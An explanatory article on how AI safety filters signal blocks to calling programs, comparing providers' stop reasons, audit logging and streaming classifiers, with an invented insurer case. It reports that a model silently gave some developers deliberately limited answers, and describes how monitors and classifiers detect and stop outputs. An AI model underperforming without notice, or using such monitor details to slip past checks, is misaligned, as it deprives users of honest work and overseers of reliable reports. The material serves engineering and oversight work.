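# How safety filters report what they block: stop signals, audit logs and notice to downstream components

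## What does it mean for a safety filter to declare a halt?

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a component of an AI product, separate from the main model, that checks the model's inputs, outputs or tool calls against a policy. A *block* is the filter's decision to withhold an input, output or tool call. A *halt* occurs when a block causes the response or task to stop. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated document systems all run such filters, and the people and programs that use the results often cannot see the filter working.

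A *declared halt* is a halt that the system reports with an explicit, machine-readable signal, so that nobody mistakes it for a normal result. The phrase is not an established term, but engineers of dependable computer systems have long distinguished similarly between failures that a system signals and those it does not.

### The path of a request

Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* documents a software library for building agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools. It describes the usual order of checks. An input filter first checks the user's prompt. If the prompt passes, the model reads it and either writes an answer or proposes a tool call, such as fetching a web page or writing a file. One filter checks the details of the call before the tool runs, and another checks the tool's result before the model reads it. This loop may repeat many times.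 An output filter then checks the final answer before it reaches the caller, the program that made the request. Microsoft places filters at the same four points in Foundry, its platform for hosting models and agents.

The caller usually passes the answer on to another recipient, such as a second agent, a database, a spreadsheet or a clerk. Each of these is a *downstream component*, meaning anything or anyone that receives what a filter has passed on.

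A filter can check only what passes through the point where it sits, so the absence of a block signal is reassuring only if a filter was in place to check. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and identify which ones a control can check from each commonly used position. No control outside the operating system's kernel can check five of these paths, including background processes that keep running after the tool call returns. Configuration can leave similar gaps. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail entirely overrides its underlying model's guardrail, so if the agent's guardrail has no control for violent content at the tool stages, tool traffic is not scanned for it.

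### How filters reach a verdict

The simplest filters apply fixed rules. Pydantic's card-number detector looks for runs of 13 to 19 digits that pass a standard checksum. Rules are fast and predictable, but they check only the form of the text. The same library's email detector matches part of an ordinary software command as an address and replaces it, so the command no longer runs.

A classifier gives a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the filter blocks. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put such a filter in front of a small language model. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of prompts labelled harmful that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while the share of harmless prompts that got no answer rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. Most of these unanswered harmless prompts were false positives, meaning the filter blocked content that the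 policy allows.

A general language model can also act as the judge, with the policy written in its prompt. Databricks lets customers write these prompts. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared this design with text retrieval, a purpose-trained classifier and a hybrid, and chose a general model for both input and output as the best balance of speed, simplicity and range.

Any of these can break down before it returns a result. A system *fails open* if it then lets the content through, and *fails closed* if it withholds the content. When a check crashes in Pydantic's library, the run stops, so the system fails closed. But if a check returns the word "unsafe" where the library expects true or false, the content currently passes, because the software treats any non-empty text as true.

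### A block is not a refusal

A *model refusal* is the model's own decision not to do what someone asked, usually expressed in ordinary text. It is easy to confuse with a filter's halt, partly because the same word is used for both. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a filter cuts off a response, the reply carries the stop reason "refusal", while a refusal by the model itself comes back as a standard text answer. A stop reason is one kind of *stop signal*, which is the field, status or error code that gives the reason generation ended. Formats also differ between providers. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of office agents, halts appeared as a stop reason with no content, a failed call or a fixed sentence of reply.

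The difference matters when counting outcomes. In one configuration, Cognetti and Krishnamachari sorted 970 prompts into 662 blocked at input, 13 blocked at output, 15 refused by the model and 280 answered. They could identify the blocks directly from the filter's scores, but they had to find the refusals by searching the answers for 14 stock patterns. This search marked three harmless prompts as refused, although one of them, a question about pineapples joining political parties, had received a proper answer.

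### Six things a filter can do

Stopping is one of several ways a filter can respond to a detection. The table shows six, each in a form that a downstream component can recognise and in one that it cannot.

| Intervention | Declared | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Only record it | The whole answer arrives with a label for the category detected | The whole answer arrives; the detection goes to a log that the caller never sees |
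| Stop | A status or error code marks the request as blocked by a filter | An empty string, or a polite sentence in the place of an answer |
| Remove a part | A marker stands in the gap and a field reports the removal | The remaining text closes over the gap (a *silent drop*) |
| Rewrite | The new text carries a flag for the alteration | The new text arrives alone (a *silent rewrite*) |
| Reroute to another model | The response names the model that answered and the reason for the switch | The second model's answer arrives under the first model's name |
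| Weaken the answer | A notice states that the system limited its help | A poorer answer passes for the model's best |

Products already offer most of these, and often let the developer choose between the two columns. Some options only record. LiteLLM's *Microsoft Purview Guardrail* has a mode that sends prompts and responses for audit and never blocks, while Microsoft's "annotate" action labels the content. Among options that stop, a single library can fall in both columns. Pydantic's output filter raises an error when it blocks, because the model has already produced something unwanted and the caller must decide what to do next. Its input filter by default returns a refusal message in place of the answer, which a person will understand but a program may well store as the answer.

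Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the manual of another filtering toolkit, illustrates removal with a model that outputs "damn you!". The "fix" setting returns "you!" to the caller, with no mark where the first word was, while "filter" and "refrain" return an empty response. Placeholders are better, though only a human reader may notice them. In another of the toolkit's examples, Guardrails AI replaces a name and an email address with visible placeholders, but the accompanying field still shows that validation passed, so a program that reads only that field cannot detect the change.

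Rewriting is harder to notice, since the result is fluent and complete. The filter around *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, can send the model an internal repair prompt, check the new version and return the corrected text. Existing client programs work with it unchanged, but they also have no code to look for a correction. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suppressed any reply that a moderation filter flagged and generated new ones until one passed. This protected participants, but the reply they saw was not always the model's first.

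When a product reroutes a blocked request to another model, usually a less capable one, the second answer is a *fallback*. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 handed work to an older model part-way through, and the notice appeared in a separate log event, not in the response. The evaluators had to separate tasks Fable 5 had done alone from those two models had shared. Weakening is the rarest and most disputed of the six. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* that Fable 5 at first gave some AI developers deliberately limited answers without notice, a safeguard that Anthropic later replaced with a fallback.

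### Four tests for a declared halt

A halt counts as declared if it meets four conditions.

1. A program can recognise it from a field, status or error code, without having to interpret prose.
2. It differs from an empty result, from a complete result and from a technical failure.
3. It survives each hand-over, as far as the last program or person who relies on the result.
4. It leaves a record in an *audit log*, a lasting account of filter decisions that someone can review later.

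Whether a halt meets the first two conditions depends partly on the receiver. According to Anthropic's documentation, a block arrives as a successful web response or, in a batch of requests, as a "succeeded" result. The stop reason identifies the block unambiguously, but a monitoring program that counts only errors will miss it. Researchers who read the signal can account for missing outputs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid output for 14 of the 600 mental-health texts in *CRADLE Bench* (2025), and the logs listed prohibited content as the reason for all 14. *CRADLE Bench* could therefore report the model's results both without those cases and with them counted as errors.

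A stop signal is most easily lost when one program passes it to another. A filter may raise a clear error, and the next program may catch it and return an empty string so that the rest of the job can continue. Logs can also be incomplete. Pydantic's library writes a trace entry for each block and redaction, and never stores the redacted text. But when a filter sends an answer back for another try, the trace shows only a normal model request.

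### An invented example: the insurer's letters

In an invented case, an insurer uses a language model to summarise customers' letters. A second program searches each summary for concerns staff should know about and stores them in the customer's file. One letter comes from a woman whose claim for a flooded kitchen has dragged on for five months. Near the end of the letter, she writes that she has thought about hurting herself.

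The model produces an accurate summary that includes this. The output filter scores the summary above its threshold for self-harm and blocks it. The code that connects the two programs can pass on only text, so it passes on an empty string and reports success. The second program finds no concerns in the empty string, and the database records "no concerns". A claims handler opens the file, sees the entry and moves on to the kitchen.

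No component has malfunctioned, but an empty string can mean either "there was nothing to report" or "a filter withheld the report", and the database can record only the first. If the entry had been left blank, someone might have opened the letter.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 models through 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, three times each. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts. The affected turns carried a content-filter flag, but the testing program logged them as successful calls, never retried them, and copied the empty string into the conversation history. A turn that followed a blank was itself blank 84.9% of the time, against 1.4% otherwise. Most runs of blanks began at the model's first turn, however, so the copying did not start them. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the model's provider or an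 intermediate gateway had done the filtering. Blanks were most common, at 34.2%, in conversations with an escalating pattern of distress, but the rate was only 0.8% in those about suicidal ideation, so they did not track the level of danger.

These losses also distort totals, because the missing items are not a random sample. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a provider's filter blocked scoring for about 1.1% of inputs at one stage, but for about 4.8% of those from searches for nudity. The audit therefore undercounts the categories it set out to measure, though even under the worst-case assumptions its headline rates change by at most three percentage points. An insurer that counted distressed customers from its database would also undercount them, and without a record of refusals it could not estimate by how much.

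If the filter declares a halt on the same letter, it still blocks the summary but returns a status of "blocked", the stage (output), the category (self-harm) and a reference number. The connecting code passes all of this to the second program, which reads the status first and does not search for concerns, since it has no summary to search. The database has a separate value, "not assessed: filter block", and accepts "no concerns" only with a completed summary. The letter goes to a queue for trained staff, and one of them reads it that afternoon. The audit log records the time, the filter, the category and the name of the person who took over.

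*A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* describes a constructed case with a similar remedy. In this case the error comes from the model, whose summary of a counselling session leaves out signs of hopelessness. A safety check holds the summary as a draft until a clinician has compared it with the source, and the final record keeps the warning, the reviewer's identity and the time of the decision.

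The insurer's filter may still have been wrong to block the summary, since a self-harm policy is hardly meant to keep an accurate account of a customer's distress from staff who need it. Such mistakes are fairly common. In the Jev study, one of the researchers read the 13 answers that the output filter had blocked and found that six were safe. If the filter declares its halts, the insurer can find every letter marked "not assessed", see that the most urgent ones are being blocked, and change the threshold.

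## How do model providers signal a block to the calling program?

The insurer's code can pass on a halt only if the model's provider signals one. A program sends requests to a hosted model over the web through an application programming interface (API), and the provider returns a status code and a body for each. The status code is part of HTTP, the web's transfer protocol, in which 200 means success and 400 means the server rejected the request. The body is structured text in JSON format, with named fields for the answer, the reason generation ended and other details. A field with no information often holds the value "null".

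A provider can signal a block in the status code, in a field of the response body or in the text of the answer. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon use different methods, and some treat a blocked prompt differently from a blocked answer. The samples below show only the fields related to a block.

### Anthropic

When one of Anthropic's filters stops a request before any output, the caller receives status 200 and a body like this:

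```json
{
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "category": "cyber",
    "explanation": "This request was declined because ..."
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal. Three of them, "cyber", "bio" and "general_harms", cover harmful uses. "frontier_llm" covers help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and "reasoning_extraction" covers requests to write out the model's internal reasoning. So a "refusal" does not always mean that the request was dangerous. A developer can trigger "reasoning_extraction" by accident by adding a "reasoning" field to the output format or telling the model to fill in a scratchpad before it answers. The remedy in that case is to change the prompt, but for most other refusals Anthropic suggests trying another of its models.

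The category also affects the bill. Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output if the category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. It does not charge for such refusals in the other two categories or with no category. The response lists counts of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) whether or not Anthropic charges for them, so customers also need the category to check an invoice.

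Both the category and the explanation are null when a refusal fits no named category. A program that detects refusals by checking for a category will miss these, so Anthropic tells developers to test the stop reason instead. It also tells them to display the explanation, not parse it, because the wording may change.

Anthropic returns some rejections as errors rather than as successful responses. For example, a request that fails a validation or copyright check gets a 400 error. After a filter's refusal, the program has to remove or rephrase the turn that caused it, because Anthropic warns that the conversation will otherwise keep drawing refusals. A program that missed the first refusal would then receive more, which is one possible explanation for the runs of blank replies in *DistressBench*.

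### Microsoft

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform, behind filters of its own. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt fails with status 400:

```json
{ "error": { "code": "content_filter", "param": "prompt", "status": 400 } }
```

A blocked answer arrives with status 200, and the signal moves to the "finish reason", another name for the stop reason. Here the caller has asked for two answers and the filter has withheld one:

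```json
{
  "choices": [
    { "index": 0, "text": "A complete answer.", "finish_reason": "stop" },
    { "index": 1, "text": "", "finish_reason": "content_filter" }
  ]
}
```

A program that checks only the first answer will miss the block. It also can't rely on the text being empty, because part of a long answer sometimes comes back.

Microsoft can also attach annotations that give the filter's findings for each category. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, they show a severity level and whether the filter blocked the content. For other risks, such as attempts to override the model's instructions, they include separate "detected" and "filtered" flags, so a program can tell whether the filter blocked the content or only labelled it. Personal data has a third flag, "redacted", which marks an answer with a part removed. These details depend on the API version. Microsoft detects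 personal data only in the preview version of January 2025 or later, so on an older version a missing annotation does not mean that the text is free of personal data.

Category results are useful when the filter is wrong. dw-eastwind (2026), in *HTTP 400 content_filter error triggered by industrial safety product procurement query*, described a quotation system for safety and monitoring equipment in which a routine product search failed with this error. The error body included a second code, "ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation", and identified the category that triggered the filter. The system can use that information to tell the buyer that a filter stopped the search. A buyer who saw only a generic failure might think the product does not exist.

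If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft's service returns the answer unfiltered, with status 200 and an ordinary finish reason. The only warning is an error in the annotations with the code "content_filter_error", so programs that don't check for it won't detect the failure.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has two main interfaces. In the older one, Chat Completions, a filtered answer ends with the finish reason "content_filter". In the newer one, Responses, the answer has the status "incomplete" and another field gives the reason:

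```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "incomplete_details": { "reason": "content_filter" }
}
```

An answer that reaches its length limit is also "incomplete", so a program has to read the reason as well as the status.

OpenAI also separates refusals from answers. Developers often require answers in a fixed structure, such as one field for each step of a calculation. A refusal would not fit that structure, so OpenAI puts it in a separate field or, in the Responses API, in a content item with the type "refusal". The guide attributes these refusals to the model, but comments in its sample code attribute them to OpenAI's safety system. A program can therefore detect that it has received a refusal instead of an answer, but it can't determine which component refused.

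A program should not treat a null refusal field as proof that the model did what the user asked. In August 2024, a developer reported in *The refusal in the API is always null* that GPT-4o mini had answered a question about bomb-making with an apology in the ordinary text, while the refusal field stayed null. In another thread, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a developer eventually saw the field filled in a request that imposed a strict structure. Both threads concern models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

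Providers report some blocks as errors. OpenAI's *Get a model response* lists 21 error codes for Responses, which include both policy decisions, such as "bio_policy" and "image_content_policy_violation", and technical faults, such as "server_error" and "image_too_large". A program that retries after any error will keep resending a blocked prompt.

The names of error codes can also mislead. In 2025 a developer posted a policy block in *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* with the code "invalid_prompt" and the type "invalid_request_error", which suggest a formatting mistake. Only the message mentioned the usage policy. In *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, Alex quoted two errors that both began "Invalid prompt". The rest of the wording showed that one concerned attempts to copy a model's reasoning and the other concerned biosecurity. The "bio_policy" code in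 OpenAI's current list is a more reliable way to tell such blocks apart, because messages are written for people and their wording can change.

An error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation" can carry more detail than any other signal described here. It can include a public explanation, a class such as "potentially unintended destructive activity", an instruction for continuing and an identifier the caller can use to resume the review. A developer could use these to show a person what the system was about to do and ask whether it should go on. But most of these details are optional, and OpenAI warns that programs must accept classes not yet on its list.

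OpenAI's cybersecurity filter uses another code:

```json
{ "error": { "code": "cyber_policy" } }
```

This code is missing from the list of 21, so a program needs a rule for codes it does not recognise. The code's meaning also depends on the customer. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the error usually means that suspicious traffic has passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily suspended access, so the request that receives it may be harmless. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, it can also mean that a classifier found the specific request suspicious. Rewording the prompt might help in that case, but it will not restore suspended access.

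### Google

Google's Gemini models answer with status 200 whether a filter blocks the prompt or the answer, but the reason appears in different places. After a blocked prompt, the response has no answer, and a part called prompt feedback gives the reason:

```json
{ "promptFeedback": { "blockReason": "SAFETY" } }
```

After a blocked answer, the reason is attached to the answer itself, which Google calls a candidate:

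```json
{ "candidates": [ { "finishReason": "SAFETY" } ] }
```

When Google Cloud blocks an image, it gives a finish reason such as "IMAGE_SAFETY" or "IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT". If the model itself declines to draw something, it usually returns a text explanation with the finish reason "STOP", the same as for a completed answer.

When a prompt is blocked, the response contains no candidates. A program that tries to read the first candidate without checking for this may crash or substitute an empty string. The empty string is probably harder to notice than a crash and may go undetected for months.

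Google's image generation model, Imagen, can signal a block by returning fewer images than the caller requested. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, the filters blocked any images that are missing. To detect this, a program has to compare the number it requested with the number it received. The response can also be empty. In *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200*, ApsidD describes requesting a picture of two presidents meeting and getting a successful response with no images and no reason, although a prompt for one president worked.

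The "includeRaiReason" setting, now on by default, adds a reason to the response when a request is blocked. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer with the setting on requested a close-up of a short-haired man in a suit. The filters removed the only image, and the response included a plain message and a support code. Google publishes a table that matches these codes to categories, so the developer could look up which category the filter had detected. A program that turns the setting off has to rely on the number of images returned to detect a block.

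### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models from several developers, lets each customer write the message that appears when a guardrail blocks. That message then takes the place of the answer, in the same field and with status 200. In this sample the wording is invented:

```json
{
  "output": { "message": { "content": [
    { "text": "Sorry, our assistant can't discuss that topic." }
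  ] } },
  "stopReason": "guardrail_intervened"
}
```

Replacing blocked text with a message works well in a chat window, where the user sees a polite sentence in the company's own style and the developer needs no extra code. The stop reason is also unambiguous, but a program that extracts only the text does not read it.

Customers can request a trace to find out why a guardrail blocked something. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* defines the trace's main fields, which are the reason for the action, assessments of the input and output, and the model's own output. All of these are optional, so a program must handle traces without them. Because a trace can include the model's output, a developer who copies whole traces into a general log may store the text that the guardrail was meant to withhold.

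### The signals compared

| Event | Error or success? | Which stage acted? | Reason | Can it pass for ordinary model text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: filter refusal | Success (200) | Not stated; token counts show whether output had begun | Category and explanation, either of which may be null | Not if empty; a partial answer can |
| Microsoft: blocked prompt | Error (400) | Input | Often results by category | No |
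| Microsoft: blocked answer | Success (200) | Output | Annotations, sometimes missing | Yes, if part of the answer or an apology comes with it |
| OpenAI: filtered answer | Success, marked as filtered or incomplete | Usually not stated | Only "content_filter" | A partial answer can |
| OpenAI: policy error | Error | The request or the whole account | A code, with more detail for some policies | No |
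| OpenAI: refusal field | Success | The model or a safety system | An explanation in prose | No, if the program reads the field |
| Google: blocked prompt | Success (200) | Input | A block reason | No |
| Google: blocked answer | Success (200) | Output | A finish reason | A partial answer can, and missing images may go unnoticed |
| Bedrock: guardrail block | Success (200) | Shown only in the optional trace | Shown only in the optional trace | Yes, the customer's message looks like an answer |
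| Any provider: model refusal in plain text | Success | The model | Only what the model writes | Yes, it is model text |

### Blocks that count as successes

Only Microsoft's blocked prompts and OpenAI's policy errors would show up on an ordinary error graph. If a law firm sends Anthropic a batch of 20,000 contracts to summarise overnight and the filter refuses 400, the batch still lists all 20,000 as "succeeded". The error graph would look the same if the filter refused 4,000, so a faulty filter update could go unnoticed until a lawyer opened an empty summary.

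Anthropic advises recording a separate event for every refusal. A firm that sends refused requests to a fallback model should also count that model's answers and raise an alert when the number of refusals and the number of fallback answers diverge. In a batch, the program has to read the stop reason of each "succeeded" item to find refusals.

Providers have good reasons to return a success code when they block a request. The server did receive a valid request and process it as intended, and a success code keeps crude retry loops from resending the prompt. Streaming, in which the provider sends an answer piece by piece, also limits the choice of code, because HTTP sends the status code before the body. By the time an output filter acts, the caller may already have received a 200. An error can still arrive among the later pieces, as OpenAI's "cyber_policy" sometimes does, but it cannot change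 the status code. Whatever the code, the provider is free to put a clear signal in the body, but developers then have to know that the signal exists and write code to read it.

Canned messages cause an error that a check for empty strings would miss, though that check would have caught the original mistake. If the insurer's summaries ran through Bedrock, the blocked summary of the flooded-kitchen letter would arrive as "Sorry, our assistant can't discuss that topic", and the second program would again record "no concerns". The same could happen to a column of translated reviews or a set of training examples, where an apology may be stored among thousands of real answers. To avoid this, the program has to test the stop reason before it stores any text.

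That test misses a refusal written as ordinary prose, because the stop reason is the same as for a finished answer. Searching for stock phrases is unreliable, as in the Jev study. Requiring a structured answer is more reliable. If the insurer's program requires a named list of concerns and a yes-or-no field for whether the assessment was completed, a plain apology will not fit, and the program can send the letter to a person. But OpenAI warns that a model may invent content to fill a structure when the input does not suit the task, so developers should also give the model an explicit way to report that it could not answer.

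Programs that use several providers need to translate these signals into a common set of outcomes. A workable set would distinguish a complete answer, a partial answer, a block at input, a block at output, a model refusal, a technical failure and an answer that no filter checked. The translation should also keep the provider's original code. Otherwise "cyber_policy" and "image_content_policy_violation" both become "blocked", and the operator loses the detail needed to choose a remedy.

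### Blocks without a usable reason

The documented fields may not show why a filter acted. In *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only*, LaBossiere (2026) sent GPT-5.2 on Azure questions of the form "What does this company do?". Each reply contained the stock apology "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" and gave "content_filter" as the reason, but the field for the filter's findings was null. A day earlier, the filter for protected text had been identified as the cause of similar blocks, and LaBossiere had then set it to label content without blocking it.

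A volunteer moderator suggested that Azure has a second, built-in layer of filtering that customers cannot configure, and that its blocks leave the findings empty. This would explain the null field, but it was the moderator's inference, not a statement by Microsoft. The moderator also said the new setting might never have been applied to the model in use. The developer cannot tell from the response which explanation is right, and so does not know whether to correct a setting, reword the question or report a fault.

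Yoshioka (2025) describes another case in *"I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." and incomplete status*. With all configurable filters off, Yoshioka sent GPT-4.1 the Japanese word dorayaki, a bean-filled pancake. The model returned the apology and the status "incomplete" when the first part of the word was in hiragana, but answered normally when that part was in katakana, another Japanese script. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff attributed the apology to the model's own safety behaviour, not to Azure's content filter.

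The status makes that explanation doubtful. OpenAI's reference gives four reasons for an incomplete response: a length limit, a message limit, a content filter and a redirection by the caller. It does not list refusal by the model. Yoshioka's code printed the status but not the reason, which might have shown whether a filter was involved.

Mujtaba (2026) reports in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* that requests about medical appointments and a job portal got the same apology. People who replied suggested a built-in safety layer, stricter behaviour in GPT-5.4 models and heavy server load in one region as possible causes. Moving to another region apparently solved the problem. If load was the cause, a technical failure produced the apology, and the best response would have been to wait and try again. A program can't tell whether to wait or reword the request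 if an overloaded server and a safety block both return the same sentence.

Annotations can also contradict the block. GDB (2024), in *Getting useful content filtering result for troubleshooting in Azure OpenAI*, posted a blocked response in which every category was marked "safe" and nothing was marked as filtered. Microsoft may have fixed the fault since, but the example still supports testing the finish reason first, because a program that checked only the annotations would have missed the block.

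A missing reason for a block is a bigger problem in longer tasks. In *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed*, Muru S (2026) describes running a research agent on Azure that searched and fetched internal files through a tool. The agent worked for some time before the run ended as "incomplete" because of a content filter. In a related post, *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, the developer found nothing in the files that should have triggered a filter, and asked how to see the trigger or save intermediate results.

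The "content filter" signal does not identify which of the many prompts, searches and files caused the stop. Microsoft's test playground shows the risk a guardrail detected and the stage at which it acted. If the response had included the same two details, the developer would have known whether to look at the plan, the fetched files or the final report.

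## What happens when a filter stops a response part-way through?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so a long answer can take half a minute. Chat products usually stream it piece by piece so that the user can start reading straight away. Streaming makes filtering harder because the output filter has to check an incomplete answer, and the caller may already have the first few paragraphs by the time the filter detects a problem.

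*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between delay and exposure. A product can hold text back until the filter has checked it, which keeps the user waiting. Or it can send the text at once and check it afterwards, in which case the user may read something the filter would have blocked.

### Holding text back or checking it alongside

Microsoft offers both designs on Azure. In the default mode, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service repeats these steps until the answer ends:

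1. It collects newly written text in a buffer.
2. The filter checks the buffered text.
3. If the text passes, the service sends it to the caller as one chunk. If it fails, the service sends an error instead.

The caller never receives unchecked text, but the answer arrives in bursts. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, passes on a remedy suggested by users: switching to Microsoft's other mode, the asynchronous filter.

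In asynchronous mode, the service sends each token immediately while the filter checks the text in parallel. The filter's verdicts follow in separate messages that contain no new text, and each gives the range of characters it covers and how far the filter has checked. If the filter finds a violation, the stream ends with the finish reason "content_filter". Microsoft guarantees this signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

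When Microsoft (2023) announced the asynchronous filter, only approved customers could use it. Any customer can now turn it on, but Microsoft still recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Microsoft's commitment to defend customers against copyright claims may not cover text that the filter flags as protected material only after delivery.

Amazon Bedrock has the same two modes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that guardrails cannot mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode, since the caller may already have the text. OpenAI's open-source guardrails library is stricter by default and waits for every check on the whole answer to finish. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that turning on streaming may briefly expose text that breaks the rules.

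Some products combine these designs. A Cisco gateway, a program that sits between applications and model providers, holds back the first 1,024 bytes of an answer. It then sends text on and rescans the answer after every 500 new characters. These rescans use only fixed rules, because a language model would be too slow to judge every chunk. A fuller check runs once the answer is complete, so a violation that the rules miss may be detected only after delivery.

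OpenAI imposes the delay selectively. Under its *Safety checks*, a user whose requests look suspicious may have to wait while extra checks run on the full answer, and receives no text if the answer fails them. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began notifying users of Codex, its coding tool, when a request needs additional checks. The answer then continues, or the user sees "This content can't be shown". If an account sends many requests that look risky, the checks can temporarily apply to all its requests, including harmless ones. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the checks also apply in ChatGPT. For a program that calls the API, the only sign of the checks may be a slow response, and a program with a short time limit could stop waiting and record a technical failure.

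### How long is the delay or the exposure?

The time involved in either design depends on how fast the model writes. The table assumes three speeds and four characters per token, so the time in seconds is the number of characters divided by four times the speed in tokens per second. These times don't include the check. The 50-character buffer matches the default interval in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), and the 1,024-character buffer matches Cisco's for plain English text.

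| Assumed speed | Exposure in a 1,000-character window | Wait for first text, 50-character buffer | Wait for first text, 1,024-character buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 12.5 s | 0.63 s | 12.8 s |
| 50 tokens per second | 5 s | 0.25 s | 5.1 s |
| 100 tokens per second | 2.5 s | 0.13 s | 2.6 s |

At 50 tokens per second, offending text could be on the screen for 5 seconds before the stop signal arrives. A buffer of about 250 tokens would make the user wait about 5 seconds for the first word.

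People read much more slowly than models write. Suppose someone reads four words a second, at six characters a word including the space. If the offending text comes at the very start of the answer, they read about 20 words of it in the 5 seconds the signal may take to arrive. If it comes 1,000 characters in, it appears after 5 seconds and the signal follows by the tenth second, but the reader takes about 42 seconds to reach it. An application that acts promptly can therefore often remove the text before anyone reads it. A downstream program reads faster than a person and may process all 1,000 characters before the signal arrives.

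Buffering can add little delay if the checks are quick. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back one sentence at a time and checks it while the model writes the next. Its simulation used answers of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds for each check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to the whole answer. Running the checks while the model wrote added 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because the user waited only for the final check. At 320 tokens per second, the model wrote faster than the filter could check, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

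### How a classifier decides to stop a stream

An ordinary classifier reads a finished text and gives it one score. To use it on a stream, a product has to run it repeatedly as the text grows. If the product rechecks a 1,024-token answer from the beginning after every 32 tokens, the classifier processes 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the length of the answer. A streaming classifier keeps its earlier results and scores each token once. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of filters from the developers of the Qwen models, found that its streaming version's processing time grew almost in proportion to the answer's length.

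Each score estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. A single token can score high by mistake, so Qwen3Guard-Stream stops only after two unsafe tokens in a row to avoid cutting off harmless answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a filter that stops when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, so it can still catch a harmful answer only a few tokens long. The verdict is then final, even if the rest of the answer would have been harmless.

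Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard instead estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a response are. They tested it on 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the sentence where the harm began. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence and missed 4.9%, while the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model stopped 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. But someone who reviews the block later may find nothing wrong in the delivered text, because the filter acted on what the model was likely to write next.

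Anthropic's system combines a very cheap classifier with a more accurate one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works:

1. A linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of the main model's internal activations, scores every exchange as the model writes. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing.
2. The system smooths the scores with a moving average, which gives a single odd token little influence.
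3. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the answer together with the prompt.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier, to reach a final verdict.

Most traffic never reaches the second classifier, which takes more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a filter's verdicts are normally recorded without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It needed 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, cites Anthropic's estimate that the overhead is roughly 1% of computing on Claude Opus 4.0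 traffic, against 23.7% for the first published version. OpenAI also serves two of its GPT-5.6 models with classifiers that read activations and can stop an answer while the model is writing it.

General-purpose streaming filters have much higher false positive rates in tests. Yu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 15.3% of safe answers, depending on the test set. Their own filter, SentGuard, wrongly flagged 7.41% on average and caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 5.4% of safe answers in one test set and 27.0% in another.

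These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. The test sets contain many safe answers about alarming subjects, whereas most live traffic is ordinary. Cunningham and colleagues built and tested their classifiers for a narrow policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their figure also counts both correct and mistaken refusals, so false positives make up at most 0.05% of traffic.

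Repeated checks also give a filter more chances to be wrong. If each of 16 checks had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 7.7% of safe answers would be cut off. Real checks are not independent, because they cover mostly the same text, but a single false alarm still ends the answer.

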